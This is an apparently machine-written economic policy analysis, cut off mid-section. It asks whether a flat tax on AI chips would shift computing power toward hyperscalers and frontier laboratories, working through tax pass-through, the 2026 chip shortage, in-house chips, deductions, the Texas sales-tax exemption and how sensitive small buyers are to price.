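# Whether a flat tax on AI chips concentrates computing power among the richest AI developers

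## The tax, the buyers and the claim

AI accelerators are processors designed for the large amounts of parallel arithmetic that AI systems need. Nvidia sells most of them, AMD sells far fewer, and some of the largest data-center companies design their own. Developers use the chips first to train models and then to run them. The computing capacity the chips supply is called compute. A flat chip tax applies the same rate to AI accelerators regardless of who buys them. The government collects the tax from the manufacturer or importer, who then decides how much of it to add to the price.

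A 25 percent tax on a $30,000 chip comes to $7,500. If the seller passes on all of it, the buyer pays $37,500, whether that buyer is Microsoft or a university department with a grant for eight chips. Pass-through is economists' term for the share of a tax that the buyer pays through a higher price. The seller bears the rest.

A tax that takes a percentage of the price is an ad valorem tax. The alternative, a specific tax, is a fixed sum per chip or per unit of performance. On the $30,000 chip, a specific tax of $7,500 equals the 25 percent rate, but the same $7,500 is 75 percent of the price of a $10,000 chip and less than 19 percent of the price of a $40,000 one. A fixed sum per chip therefore takes a larger percentage from buyers of cheaper chips. Taxing performance removes much of that difference, though the tax is still a larger percentage of the price for any chip that is cheap for its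 speed. It is also easier to apply to chips such as Google's TPU, which Google designs for its own data centers. A chip that its user never buys on the market has no sale price, so under an ad valorem tax someone has to assign it one.

A tax on chips differs from other AI taxes mainly in when it is paid. The buyer pays it once, at purchase, so an owner who already has enough chips pays nothing until they need replacing. An electricity tax applies to old and new chips alike for every hour they run. A tax on data-center revenue depends on what the operator earns. A tax on tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, falls more on the use of finished models than on the training of new ones. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that the burden of an electricity tax roughly scales with the size of an AI company. They also note that the electricity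 AI uses is hard to separate from the rest; chips are easier to count.

A 25 percent tax on chips raises the cost of compute by less than 25 percent, because buildings, cooling and power cost money too. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) estimates that a 25 percent tariff on semiconductors and servers amounts to an effective tax of 15.6 percent on data-center construction. CCIA is a technology trade association that campaigns against such tariffs, so its forecasts of the damage need some caution.

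### What governments tax in late 2026

The United States has no flat chip tax. The closest equivalent is a 25 percent import duty on the value of a narrow class of advanced chips, in force since January 15, 2026. President Trump's proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), exempts imports for US data centers, research, startups and public-sector use, among others. CNN's *Trump enacts 25% tariff on chips* (Buchwald and Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the duty covers Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The duty rests on a national-security statute and is separate from the tariffs then under challenge at the Supreme Court.

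Few American buyers seem to pay the duty. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, writes that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country in the first half of 2026 "without meaningfully paying" it. The United States does collect the duty on chips bound for China, according to The Korea Herald's *Trump imposes 25% tariff on imports of some AI chips*, because the administration requires them to pass through the country for testing. A duty that spares most domestic buyers, large and small, is very weak evidence of how a flat tax would divide compute between them.

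The proclamation leaves room for broader, "significant" tariffs on semiconductors, and in September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described a "targeted" policy in the making. The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026) reported that companies that produce in the United States would be exempt and those that do not build there should expect the duty. The rate would then depend on who makes the chip and where, not on who buys it. No such duty appears to have taken effect by late November 2026. The tariffs on 14 economies that the administration proposed that month, under a separate trade law, exempt chips and servers, though technology imports from China would face an additional duty of up to 10 percent. Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t* gives March 11 as the deadline for final action.

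*The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, reviews the main federal proposals. They target data centers, and none is a tax on chips. Senator Ruben Gallego proposes a 10 percent excise on data-center gross revenue, Senator Ron Wyden has drafted a revenue tax with a higher rate for data centers that hyperscalers use, and Senator Bernie Moreno would tax away any incentives a data center receives from state and local government. Several bills would also end bonus depreciation for data centers, a rule that lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in the year it buys it.

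These depreciation bills come closest to a chip tax, because chips make up much of the equipment they cover, but their burden would fall differently. Losing the deduction would cost profitable companies the most. A university that buys its own servers pays no corporate income tax, so it has no deduction to lose, and the bills would affect it only through the prices cloud providers charge.

*34 Ways to Tax AI*, a Vanderbilt University paper (Ramzanali 2026), lists ten taxes on data centers and only two on chips: a tax on computer equipment, and a chip tariff or export fee. The others fall on data, AI companies and their products, automation, or capital and income in general. Faivre and Cen add Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, and a Virginia measure that appears to be the first US tax directly on data-center electricity. The flat chip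 tax is thus a minor part of the current debate. The objection to it is still worth examining because a duty like January's would become close to a flat chip tax if the government removed the exemptions.

### Who uses compute, and on what terms

In this section, large buyers are hyperscalers and frontier laboratories. Hyperscalers are the few companies that build and run the largest data centers, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. Frontier laboratories train the most capable models, and Google is both. Small buyers are universities, startups, open-source groups and nonprofits, and they include most safety researchers who work outside frontier laboratories.

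Hyperscalers mostly own their chips. But as of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development. They rent it from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. CoreWeave is a specialist cloud, meaning its main business is renting out AI chips.

The laboratories rent so much more computing power than ordinary cloud customers that they negotiate their terms. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in all of 2023. Much of the demand is contracted years ahead. The investment bank Jefferies, cited in Business Today's *Who is really paying for the AI boom?*, estimates that the top two laboratories account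 for 45 to 50 percent of Amazon's backlog of contracted future revenue, about 40 percent of Google's and 30 to 40 percent of Microsoft's.

Small buyers get their compute in more varied ways. Some own a few servers. Many rent by the hour from a hyperscaler or a specialist cloud, at or near list prices. Cloud companies and laboratories also donate credits for computing time, and public supercomputers allot time to researchers who apply for it. Only those who buy chips pay a chip tax directly. The tax reaches renters when cloud companies raise their rates, which also means that a $10,000 credit covers fewer hours. Supercomputer users may not be charged at all, but if the agency that funds the machine has a fixed budget, its next machine will have fewer chips.

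### How compute is divided

The best public figures on AI chips are broken down by owner. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned a combined 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, which express each chip as a multiple of Nvidia's H100, a standard data-center chip of recent years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's total at around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's compute. Almost 4 million of those come from Google's own TPUs.

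Epoch AI's estimates cover chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei but leave out the smaller in-house chip programs at Meta and Microsoft. Epoch AI converts chips by their maximum speed at 8-bit arithmetic, although two chips with the same rating can perform quite differently on real work. Nvidia discloses that its top four or five customers account for about half of its data-center revenue. To estimate sales to each hyperscaler, Epoch AI divides that half with the help of analysts' estimates and adjusts the result against each company's reported capital spending. The split between individual companies is therefore less certain than the total.

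The hyperscalers' share grew by eight percentage points in under two years with no chip tax in place. Anyone attributing a later rise in concentration to a tax would first have to subtract that trend.

Compute share is the part of all AI compute that a buyer or group of buyers uses, so data on who owns chips doesn't measure it directly. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Google's chips serve its laboratory Google DeepMind, its other internal needs and its outside cloud customers. If a startup rents a hundred chips from Amazon, those chips are part of Amazon's total in the ownership data, but the startup should count as a small buyer here.

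Estimates of use show less concentration. An Epoch AI analyst's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents operating worldwide at the end of 2025, or less than a quarter. The same analyst guesses that Google DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's compute, which would bring the four developers' share to at most about two-fifths. The 16 million figure assumes that chips enter use three months after they are sold. If the lag were longer, the developers' share would be higher.

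All these figures stop at the end of 2025, and buying has sped up since. The five hyperscalers' capital spending reached $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than double the figure of a year before, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). A bigger problem is that the figures group small buyers with Chinese technology companies, banks, governments and every other remaining user of AI chips. The objection is about small buyers, but their starting share is unknown, so any figure for it has to be an assumption.

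### The claim and its four links

Two measures help make the objection precise. The first is price elasticity, the percentage by which a buyer cuts purchases when the price rises by one percent. If the tax raises the price by 25 percent, a buyer with an elasticity of 0.4 cuts purchases by about 10 percent, and a buyer with an elasticity of 1.2 by about 30 percent.

The second measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, condenses a whole set of shares into one number. It is the sum of the squared shares:

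HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared percentage shares, runs from near zero when there are many tiny users to 10,000 when one user owns everything. If Google owns 25 percent of AI compute and the other four hyperscalers equally split the remaining 46 points of the group's 71 percent, the five contribute 625 + 4 × 132.25, or about 1,150 points. Any unequal split among the four would give more. The 2023 US merger guidelines count a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

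Because the index squares each buyer's share, small buyers barely affect it. Suppose a thousand equal small buyers together use 5 percent of all compute, then lose half of it while everyone else's use stays the same. Even that loss would raise an index of 1,150 by only about 60 points, and everyone else's share would rise only from 95 to 97.4 percent.

The objection to a flat chip tax is a chain of four claims:

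1. The tax raises the price that buyers pay for compute.
2. Small buyers respond by cutting their computing by a larger percentage than large buyers do.
3. The large buyers' share of compute therefore rises.
4. Independent research that depends on compute, safety research included, shrinks.

The argument depends mostly on its second link. If every buyer cut its purchases by the same percentage, total compute would fall but each buyer's share would stay the same. The fourth link depends less on the third than it seems to, because equal cuts would still leave independent researchers with less compute, even though concentration had not changed.

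No study appears to have measured how a chip tax affects concentration, and the full chain of reasoning is more often implied than argued. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, makes a version of the second link. It argues that a compute tax would raise the cost of deploying AI and that higher costs would discourage adoption, "particularly for smaller firms with fewer resources." These are firms that adopt AI in their business, such as a pharmaceutical company, and the argument does not cover developers' shares of compute or the position of researchers. ITIF also gives no figures for how much more strongly small firms would react.

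Another ITIF argument, made for a different purpose, may matter more here. ITIF warns that a compute tax would push investment abroad, and says AI firms are already looking at sites in Brazil and Mexico. If that is right and the tax is national, a company that can build a data center in another country avoids the tax on the chips it installs there, but a university laboratory with a server room cannot. Large buyers would then gain an advantage by paying less of the tax, even if they were as sensitive to price as everyone else.

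Ramzanali notes that governments have long used taxes to check concentrations of economic and political power. But he is writing about AI taxes in general, and a tax that charges all buyers the same rate does not single out the largest.

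## How much of the tax each buyer would pay

Who bears the tax depends on how much it raises the price to buyers, not on whether Nvidia or an importer is legally required to pay it. The price increase depends on whether the industry can change the number of chips it makes. The table shows the effect of a 25 percent tax, calculated on what the seller keeps, for a chip that sold for $30,000 before the tax. A price clears the market when buyers want exactly as many chips as there are.

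| Situation | Buyer pays | Seller keeps | Tax | Chips sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output, worldwide tax, price clears the market | $30,000 | $24,000 | $6,000 | Same number |
| Fixed output, US-only tax, price clears the market | $31,875 | $25,500 | $6,375 | Same worldwide, fewer in the US |
| Output expands or shrinks freely at constant cost | $37,500 | $30,000 | $7,500 | Fewer |
| Fixed output, seller has a queue and adds the tax | $37,500 | $30,000 | $7,500 | Same number |

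The top row is the least intuitive. Suppose factories can make five million chips and buyers want exactly five million at $30,000. If Nvidia added the 25 percent tax and charged $37,500, some buyers would drop out and chips would sit unsold. Nvidia does better by cutting its own price to $24,000 ($30,000 ÷ 1.25), 20 percent less than before, so that the total with tax is still $30,000. Microsoft and a university department then face the same price as before and buy the same number of chips, so the tax doesn't shift computing power toward richer buyers.

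If producers can adjust their output, buyers pay more of the tax. For a small tax in a competitive market, the standard approximation is:

pass-through = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Supply elasticity is the percentage by which output grows when the seller's price rises by one percent. With a demand elasticity of 1, buyers pay none of the tax if output can't change, 50 percent of it if supply elasticity is 1, and 80 percent if supply elasticity is 4.

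In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) assumes the elastic end of that range. He argues that if investors can easily move their money elsewhere, the cost of a tax on capital such as data centers spreads from the owners to every product that uses the compute. He writes about wages and output, not how compute is divided among developers. His argument is a good guide to chip prices over many years, but a poor one for the first year or two.

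Nvidia's market power complicates matters. South (2026), in *CEO Jensen Huang Says NVIDIA ‘Never’ Sells Chips to the Highest Bidder*, reports that the company's gross margin reached 75 percent, and at that margin a $30,000 chip costs about $7,500 to supply. Nvidia could therefore pay the whole tax and still make a large profit on each chip. Whether it would is another matter. If p is the price to the buyer, c the cost per chip, t the tax rate and D(p) the number of chips buyers want, the seller's profit is

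(p ÷ (1 + t) − c) × D(p)

The monopolist's best price under the tax is the one that maximizes (p − (1 + t)c) × D(p), so a 25 percent ad valorem tax changes that price as much as a 25 percent rise in costs would, here $1,875 per chip. If demand falls along a straight line as the price rises, the monopolist passes on half of that increase, and the buyer pays about 3 percent more. If demand has a constant elasticity consistent with a 75 percent margin, the monopolist's best price is always four times its cost, and the buyer pays 25 percent more. Both results assume that Nvidia can get as many chips made as it wants to sell.

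### The shortage of 2026

For most of 2026, chip makers could not produce enough to meet demand. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found that chip production had replaced electric power as the tightest limit on new compute. Its paper *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) traces the shortage to two inputs: advanced logic wafers, which come mostly from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and memory, which three companies dominate. Both industries invested cautiously in 2023 and 2024, and a new factory takes years to build. Long-term contracts tie up much of the existing capacity, so in parts of the supply chain no more was available at any price. TSMC's chief executive did not expect supply to meet demand until 2027. The head of SK Hynix, a memory maker, said the shortage could last until 2030.

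A second think tank, the Institute for Progress (IFP), reached much the same view in March. Its *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) describes "near-total supply inelasticity" for the year, with requests for TSMC's most advanced wafers at three times its capacity and some customers reportedly offering double the usual price. According to Herald Business' *GTC Taipei 2026 media briefing* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in Taipei after the CNAS report came out that supply was still constrained and would stay so for the foreseeable future.

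A tax that took effect in these conditions would start near the top of the table, but there are two reasons to expect that buyers would still pay part of it.

First, the shortage did not cover every chip. In late 2025 Nvidia held about 700,000 unsold H200s, a model one generation behind its best, while it had a backlog of 3.6 million orders for its Blackwell chips. IFP takes the unsold stock as a sign of weak demand at current prices. When a seller has unsold chips, a higher price can reduce sales, so the fixed-output case doesn't apply. A small buyer looking for older hardware may well be in this part of the market.

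Second, even if world output is fixed, the supply to one country may not be. IFP estimates that about 75 percent of the world's AI compute is in the United States. If only the United States taxed chips, sellers would ship more of them abroad until they kept the same amount per chip in both places. With a demand elasticity of 1 everywhere, that happens when the seller keeps 0.75 ÷ 1.25 + 0.25, or 85 percent, of the old price. American buyers then pay 6.25 percent more, as in the table's US-only row, and buyers abroad pay 15 percent less. In practice, export controls and a lack of finished data centers abroad would keep some of those chips in the United States, so the American price would rise less.

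Over a longer period, the tax would also slow the growth of supply, because a seller that keeps $24,000 instead of $30,000 has less reason to order capacity for 2029. Buyers would then pay higher prices in later years.

### When the seller has a queue

The top row also assumes that the price clears the market, which Nvidia's price may not do. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Huang said Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder. He said it sets a price, keeps to it when demand surges, and fills orders first in, first out, though it may skip a customer whose data center isn't ready. Huang has an obvious interest in saying this, and the blogger Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, calls him an unreliable narrator. Still, a backlog of millions of chips is what we would expect if the price were too low to clear the market.

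When chips are priced below the market-clearing level, some buyers get chips they would have lost in an auction, and a tax can price those buyers out. In a hypothetical example, Nvidia has 100 chips to sell at $30,000 each. Large buyers order 120 and small buyers order 40, so Nvidia allocates chips in proportion to orders, giving 75 to large buyers and 25 to small ones. Nvidia then adds a $7,500 tax to the price. Half of the small buyers' orders came from buyers who would pay at most $35,000, so they cancel, while large buyers still want 120. Nvidia still sells all 100 chips, but the small buyers' share falls from 25 to about 14, and large buyers get the other 86.

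The example depends on the small buyers cancelling more readily, which is the second step of the objection and needs its own evidence. It also assumes that Nvidia adds the tax to its list price. Nvidia has chosen to charge less than it could, so it might just as easily keep the total at $30,000, including the tax.

Most small buyers rent chips rather than queue to buy them from Nvidia, and rental prices do respond to demand. An index of rental rates for Nvidia's B200 chip, cited by CNAS, rose from about $4.40 an hour in January 2026 to more than $5.04 in mid-March. IFP reports that the median on-demand rate for an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to about $4.00 a year later, even though chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age.

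In a market like that, the rent depends on how many chips are available and how badly people want them, not on what the cloud company paid. If Nvidia adds $7,500 to the price and the cloud company still buys the chip, supply and demand don't change, so the rent stays the same and the tax comes out of the cloud company's margin. The rent goes up only if the tax leads cloud companies to buy fewer chips.

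Long contracts are an exception, because their terms can determine who pays the tax. A frontier laboratory with a multi-year contract could pay a chip tax that an hourly customer of the same cloud avoids. Repealing a Texas tax break, discussed below, would raise the same issue on a smaller scale. The National Law Review advises companies there to check the tax pass-through and change-in-law clauses in their leases, which will determine whether the landlord or the tenant pays.

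### From the price of a chip to the price of compute

If sellers pass the whole tax on to buyers, the rise in the cost of compute depends on the chips' share of that cost. If a chip made up 60 percent of the cost of running it for an hour, that cost would rise by 15 percent. In Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, 60 percent is the share of whole servers, not just chips, in the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt data center, which takes $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Another Epoch AI estimate is $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware of all kinds.

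Chips' share of an AI server's price can be inferred from an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), also a Washington think tank. CSIS's *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States' $3 Trillion AI Buildout* estimates that President Trump's proposed 100 percent tariff on semiconductors would raise the cost of an AI server by 50 to 75 percent. If sellers pass on the tariff in full, that increase equals the semiconductors' share of the server's price. CSIS starts from an industry estimate that semiconductors account for more than half of the price, and that most of this share is for AI accelerators.

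Multiplying the two ranges gives chips roughly 30 to 45 percent of the cost of owning compute, so a 25 percent chip tax would add about 7.5 to 11 percent to that cost. A tax on complete servers at the same rate would add 15 percent. These numbers are rough because CSIS's server uses the older H100, while Epoch AI's model uses the newer GB200. The CSIS range also covers every semiconductor in the server, so a tax on accelerators alone would add somewhat less. The tax would have a larger effect if the chips wore out sooner, because they would then make up a larger share of the cost. Epoch AI puts the yearly cost of its one-gigawatt data center at $8.5 billion, but at $13 billion if the hardware lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

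CSIS also argues that hyperscalers would absorb the higher cost, while smaller laboratories and startups with budgets below $10 million could no longer afford frontier compute. This is close to the full objection to a flat chip tax, but CSIS asserts the result without modeling it. Its estimate of the rise in server costs assumes a 100 percent tariff, no exemptions and sellers who pass the full tariff on to buyers. At 25 percent, the same method gives a rise of 12.5 to 19 percent. Startups with budgets below $10 million are also an odd comparison group, because they could not build frontier infrastructure even without a tariff. A startup that spent its entire $10 million on $30,000 chips would get 333 of them, and a single gigawatt of data center capacity costs thousands of times that budget.

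A better reason to think that the step from chips to compute hurts small buyers is that some of them may pay only for servers. A hyperscaler also pays for the building and the power, so the tax applies to only part of its bill. A university department may have a grant that covers servers, while the university provides the room and the electricity, which are untaxed. The costs covered by that grant would rise by the full 12.5 to 19 percent increase in the server price.

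For developers that rent chips, the percentage the tax adds depends on the rental price. Epoch AI multiplies a server's price by 0.24 to get its yearly cost, so a tax of $7,500 comes to $1,800 a year. If customers rent the chip for 70 percent of the hours in a year, that is 29 cents per rented hour. The consultancy IntuitionLabs (2026) finds that specialist clouds such as Lambda and Nebius charge roughly 40 to 70 percent less than the big three clouds for identical hardware on demand. If one of the big three charges $4 an hour and a specialist charges $2, the 29 cents adds 7 percent to the first price and about 15 percent to the second. A startup that shops around for the cheapest chips would therefore see a larger percentage increase than one that pays list price at Amazon. But so would a frontier laboratory that has negotiated a low rate, so this effect doesn't consistently favor large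 buyers.

### In-house chips and discounts

The burden would differ most clearly between companies that design their own chips and buyers, such as universities, that can't. Under a 25 percent ad valorem tax, the tax would be $7,500 on a chip bought for $30,000 but $2,500 on an equally capable in-house chip valued at $10,000. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (2025) notes that only the largest technology firms have used in-house chips, because designing them costs so much.

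The $10,000 valuation is only an illustration, but profit margins allow a rough estimate. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, an account of research by the investment firm Bernstein, puts the margin on custom chips at around 50 percent. A chip that costs $7,500 to make sells for $30,000 at Nvidia's 75 percent margin but for $15,000 at 50 percent. The tax would be $7,500 on the Nvidia chip and $3,750 on the custom chip. Google's own TPUs supply about four-fifths of its compute. If its new chips followed that mix and its TPUs matched Nvidia's chips in capability, its average tax per chip would be $4,500, or 40 percent less than a buyer with only Nvidia chips would pay.

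Most of this advantage existed before the tax, because the in-house chip was already cheaper. A percentage tax raises both prices by the same percentage, so a chip that cost half as much before the tax still costs half as much after it. The gap in dollars does grow, from $15,000 to $18,750 per chip, which gives companies large enough to design their own chips somewhat more reason to do so.

Companies that design their own chips would pay a lower percentage than other buyers if the tax authority valued those chips too low. Much of Google's cost is engineering work that doesn't appear on any invoice for the chips. If a TPU cost Google $13,000 including design and the authority valued it at $10,000, Google's real rate would be 19 percent.

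Section 4218 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which covers federal manufacturers' taxes such as the one on fishing tackle, treats a maker's use of its own goods as a sale. It bases the tax on the price at which manufacturers ordinarily sell the same or similar goods. Congress could write the same rule into a chip tax, and the dispute would then be over which chips count as similar. If Nvidia's chips count as similar to a TPU, Google would owe tax on about $30,000 per TPU. Google could argue that its TPUs already have a real price. According to IFP, Broadcom places orders with TSMC for Google's TPUs, and Marvell does so for Microsoft's and Amazon's chips, so someone pays for the chips before they reach a data center. Google would prefer to be taxed on what it pays Broadcom.

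A specific tax per unit of performance avoids the argument, because the tax is the same $7,500 on two equally capable chips, whoever made them. The owner of a $15,000 in-house chip would then pay 50 percent of its cost in tax, while the buyer of a $30,000 Nvidia chip would pay 25 percent. A legislator worried about concentration would have good reason to choose this form of tax.

Volume discounts would shift the tax burden toward small buyers only if large buyers could also bargain over the tax. H200s sold online for about $30,000 to $34,000 in early 2026. IFP observes that hyperscalers often negotiate lower prices in private, possibly below the $27,000 that Nvidia was reportedly asking of Chinese customers. Suppose a hyperscaler pays $25,000 and a startup pays $34,000. A 25 percent ad valorem tax would cost the hyperscaler $6,250 and the startup $8,500. A specific tax of $7,500 per chip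 would add 30 percent to the hyperscaler's price and 22 percent to the startup's. A customer that accounts for a tenth of Nvidia's sales might get Nvidia to absorb part of the tax, but a university would be unlikely to.

### Chips already owned and tax deductions

Because a chip tax is due only at purchase, it mainly spares the buyers that are growing slowest, rather than those that have already bought the most. OpenAI's internal forecast, reported by Epoch AI, has its data-center capacity growing from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to the low double digits in 2027. With a tax that had started at the beginning of 2026, at most 16 percent of the capacity OpenAI used two years later would be untaxed if the total reaches 12 gigawatts. A university that keeps its cluster the same size and replaces a fifth of it each year would still have 60 percent untaxed after the same two years, while a startup founded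 after the tax begins would pay it on every chip it buys.

Old chips are also worth more once new ones cost more. The owner of an untaxed H100 could rent it out or sell it at the higher price, so using it for research means forgoing more income, even though no tax is due. Whoever owned chips when the tax began gets a windfall. If a researcher rents an old chip from a cloud company, the researcher pays the market rate and the cloud company gets the windfall.

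Deductions seem to give large companies another advantage. A profitable company that pays the 21 percent federal corporate rate can deduct the cost of its chips, including the tax, so a $7,500 tax costs it $5,925. A startup without profits has to carry the deduction forward to a later year, and a university can't use it.

The deduction favors the profitable company less than it appears to, because it also covers the chip's original price. The company's after-tax cost for a $30,000 chip rises from $23,700 to $29,625, a 25 percent increase, the same as the university's. The company also pays corporate tax on whatever the chip earns. The startup is at a real disadvantage because it waits years for a deduction that its profitable competitor takes at once. A frontier laboratory that runs at a loss is in the same position.

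### The Texas exemption

Texas already taxes computing equipment at different rates for large and small buyers. The state's sales tax is 6.25 percent, but data centers that qualify for an exemption pay none of it on servers, cooling systems, generators, software or electricity for up to 15 years. According to the National Law Review, a data center needs at least 100,000 square feet, 20 well-paid jobs and $200 million of investment over five years to qualify. The exemption lasts 20 years for data centers above $500 million of investment and 40 jobs.

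A company that equips a campus with $1 billion of servers and electrical gear therefore saves $62.5 million, while a startup that puts $1 million of servers in its own office pays $62,500 in tax. Texas has other exemptions for public universities and many nonprofits, so the gap mostly affects startups and small cloud companies. They can get some of the benefit by renting from a certified data center, if the provider passes on its savings.

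Thirty-seven states offer data centers some form of sales tax exemption, and Epoch AI assumes no sales tax in its cost model because most states exempt the equipment. A flat federal chip tax would apply in addition to any state sales tax. If a 25 percent federal tax were fully passed on to buyers, a $30,000 chip would cost $37,500. A small company in Texas would then owe 6.25 percent state sales tax on the higher price, or $2,344, while an exempt hyperscaler would owe the state nothing. Both would pay 25 percent more than before, and the small company would still pay 6.25 percent more than the hyperscaler.

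The exemption may not last. On November 9, 2026, the first day for filing bills for the 2027 session, Texas lawmakers filed at least five bills to repeal it, and by evening 23 of the 31 senators and senators-elect had signed on to one of them. The state expects the exemption to cost $3.3 billion in the 2028–29 budget cycle, compared with an original estimate of $14.6 million for 2014–15. One House bill would let the 138 certified data centers keep their exemption until it expires, while the main Senate bill, according to its author, would end it for everyone. The Senate version would raise costs only for the largest buyers, leaving Texas with something close to a flat tax on servers, at a quarter of the 25 percent rate.

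### Whether thin margins make the burden heavier

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes an argument about Senator Wyden's proposed revenue tax that might also apply to a chip tax. Michel (2026), in *Senator Wyden’s AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100 Percent*, considers a model data center with $220 million in revenue and a 15 percent profit margin. A 3 percent tax on revenue costs it $6.6 million, or 20 percent of its $33 million profit. In Santa Clara County, California, other taxes already take 80 percent of profit, so nothing would be left. The tax takes a larger share of profit from less profitable companies, and at a 10 percent margin it would take 30 percent. Michel points out that if hyperscalers are also the most profitable operators, a tax meant for them would take a larger share of everyone else's profit than of theirs.

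Like a revenue tax, a chip tax ignores profit, and it can be even harsher on a cloud company that charges low prices. Suppose two cloud companies each spend $30 million a year on chips and $20 million on everything else. The first charges low prices and takes in $60 million, while the second takes in $100 million. A 3 percent revenue tax would cost the first company 18 percent of its profit and the second 6 percent. A 25 percent chip tax doesn't fall when a company charges less, as the revenue tax does, so each company would owe $7.5 million, which is 75 percent of the first company's profit and 15 percent of the second's.

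Like Michel's calculation, this one holds revenue constant. That is reasonable during a shortage, when rental prices don't depend on the cloud company's costs, though a shortage also tends to raise margins. Once supply can adjust, cloud companies pass some of the tax on to renters. Specialist clouds charge less, but their costs may also be lower, so their margins aren't necessarily thin.

For companies that use few chips, the argument reverses. Take a software startup with $100 million in revenue, $5 million in profit and $5 million of chips. It would lose 60 percent of its profit to a 3 percent revenue tax and 25 percent to a 25 percent chip tax. The burden of a chip tax depends on how much a company spends on chips compared with its profit, so a thin margin alone is a poor guide to it. The most exposed companies are cloud operators that compete on price. Some of them rent to frontier laboratories,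 but they also offer startups and academic groups the cheapest chips by the hour. If the tax drove them out of business, their customers would have to pay the hyperscalers' prices, an increase that could be several times larger than the tax.

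## How large and small buyers respond to a higher price

The objection assumes that small buyers are more sensitive to price than large ones. CNAS applies this assumption to the 2026 shortage, arguing that well-funded AI companies can probably absorb higher chip prices, while academics may no longer be able to afford the computing they need. Neither CNAS nor CSIS, in its case against tariffs, estimates how much any buyer would cut its purchases. Both treat ability to pay as if it determined the size of the cut. A company with $100 billion in the bank can afford any plausible chip tax, but it may still skip the chips that would no longer earn back their cost. A research group with no savings may buy everything it planned to and cancel its conference travel instead.

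### Research groups with fixed budgets

The simplest case is a university group whose only money for compute is a cash grant. The group spends the whole grant whatever the price, so the compute it gets equals the grant divided by the price, which means its price elasticity of demand is exactly one. A 25 percent price rise leaves it with 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80 percent, of the compute it had before, a cut of 20 percent.

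If a buyer's elasticity of demand, e, stays constant, a 25 percent price rise reduces its purchases to 1 ÷ 1.25ᵉ of their former level. A buyer with an elasticity of 0.4 then cuts its purchases by 8.5 percent, and one with an elasticity of 1.2 cuts them by 23.5 percent. Multiplying the price rise by the elasticity would give cuts of 10 and 30 percent, but that shortcut is accurate only for small price changes.

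A 25 percent tax on chips would reduce the group's compute by less than 20 percent, because chips are only part of the cost. If sellers passed the full tax on to buyers, compute might cost 10 percent more, and the group would lose 9 percent of its compute. A group whose grant pays only for servers would face a price increase of 12.5 to 19 percent and lose 11 to 16 percent of its compute.

If a grant also covers salaries and travel, the research group can move money between those and compute. If it hires one fewer assistant so that it can spend more on compute and maintain its experiments, its elasticity is below one. If it decides that compute has become poor value and spends some of that money on an assistant instead, its elasticity is above one. The group can also ask for more money in its next application. That may help the group, but not researchers as a whole if the funding agency's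 total budget stays the same, because larger grants then mean fewer grants.

The tax affects groups that have won hours on a public supercomputer only when the agency that runs the machine replaces it. If the new machine costs 15 percent more for the same capacity, an agency with a fixed budget has to buy one that is 13 percent smaller. The price elasticity of these groups' demand is therefore zero for several years and then close to one.

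The US program that gives researchers access to computing power would need little extra money to offset a higher price. Congress has approved $30 million to keep this program, the National AI Research Resource, running through fiscal year 2026. CNAS compares this with about $690 billion of planned capital spending by hyperscalers. If the program spent all its money on compute and the price rose by 10 percent, it would need another $3 million to buy the same amount, which hyperscalers spend in a little over two minutes.

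An elasticity near one is a fair assumption for research groups once their existing machines wear out. They would then cut their purchases by a larger percentage than the large buyers only if the large buyers' elasticity is below one.

### Startups and open-source groups

A startup may not cut its compute use at all in the first months after a price rise. Suppose it has enough money for two years and spends 40 percent of its budget on compute. If compute becomes 10 percent more expensive and the startup cuts nothing, its monthly costs rise by 4 percent and its money lasts 23 months instead of 24. When it asks investors for more, it either gets the money and keeps using as much compute as before, or closes and uses none. If a group of equal-sized startups made no other cuts, the price rise would have to close about 9 in every 100 of them for the group to have an elasticity of one, which seems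 like a lot for a 4 percent rise in costs.

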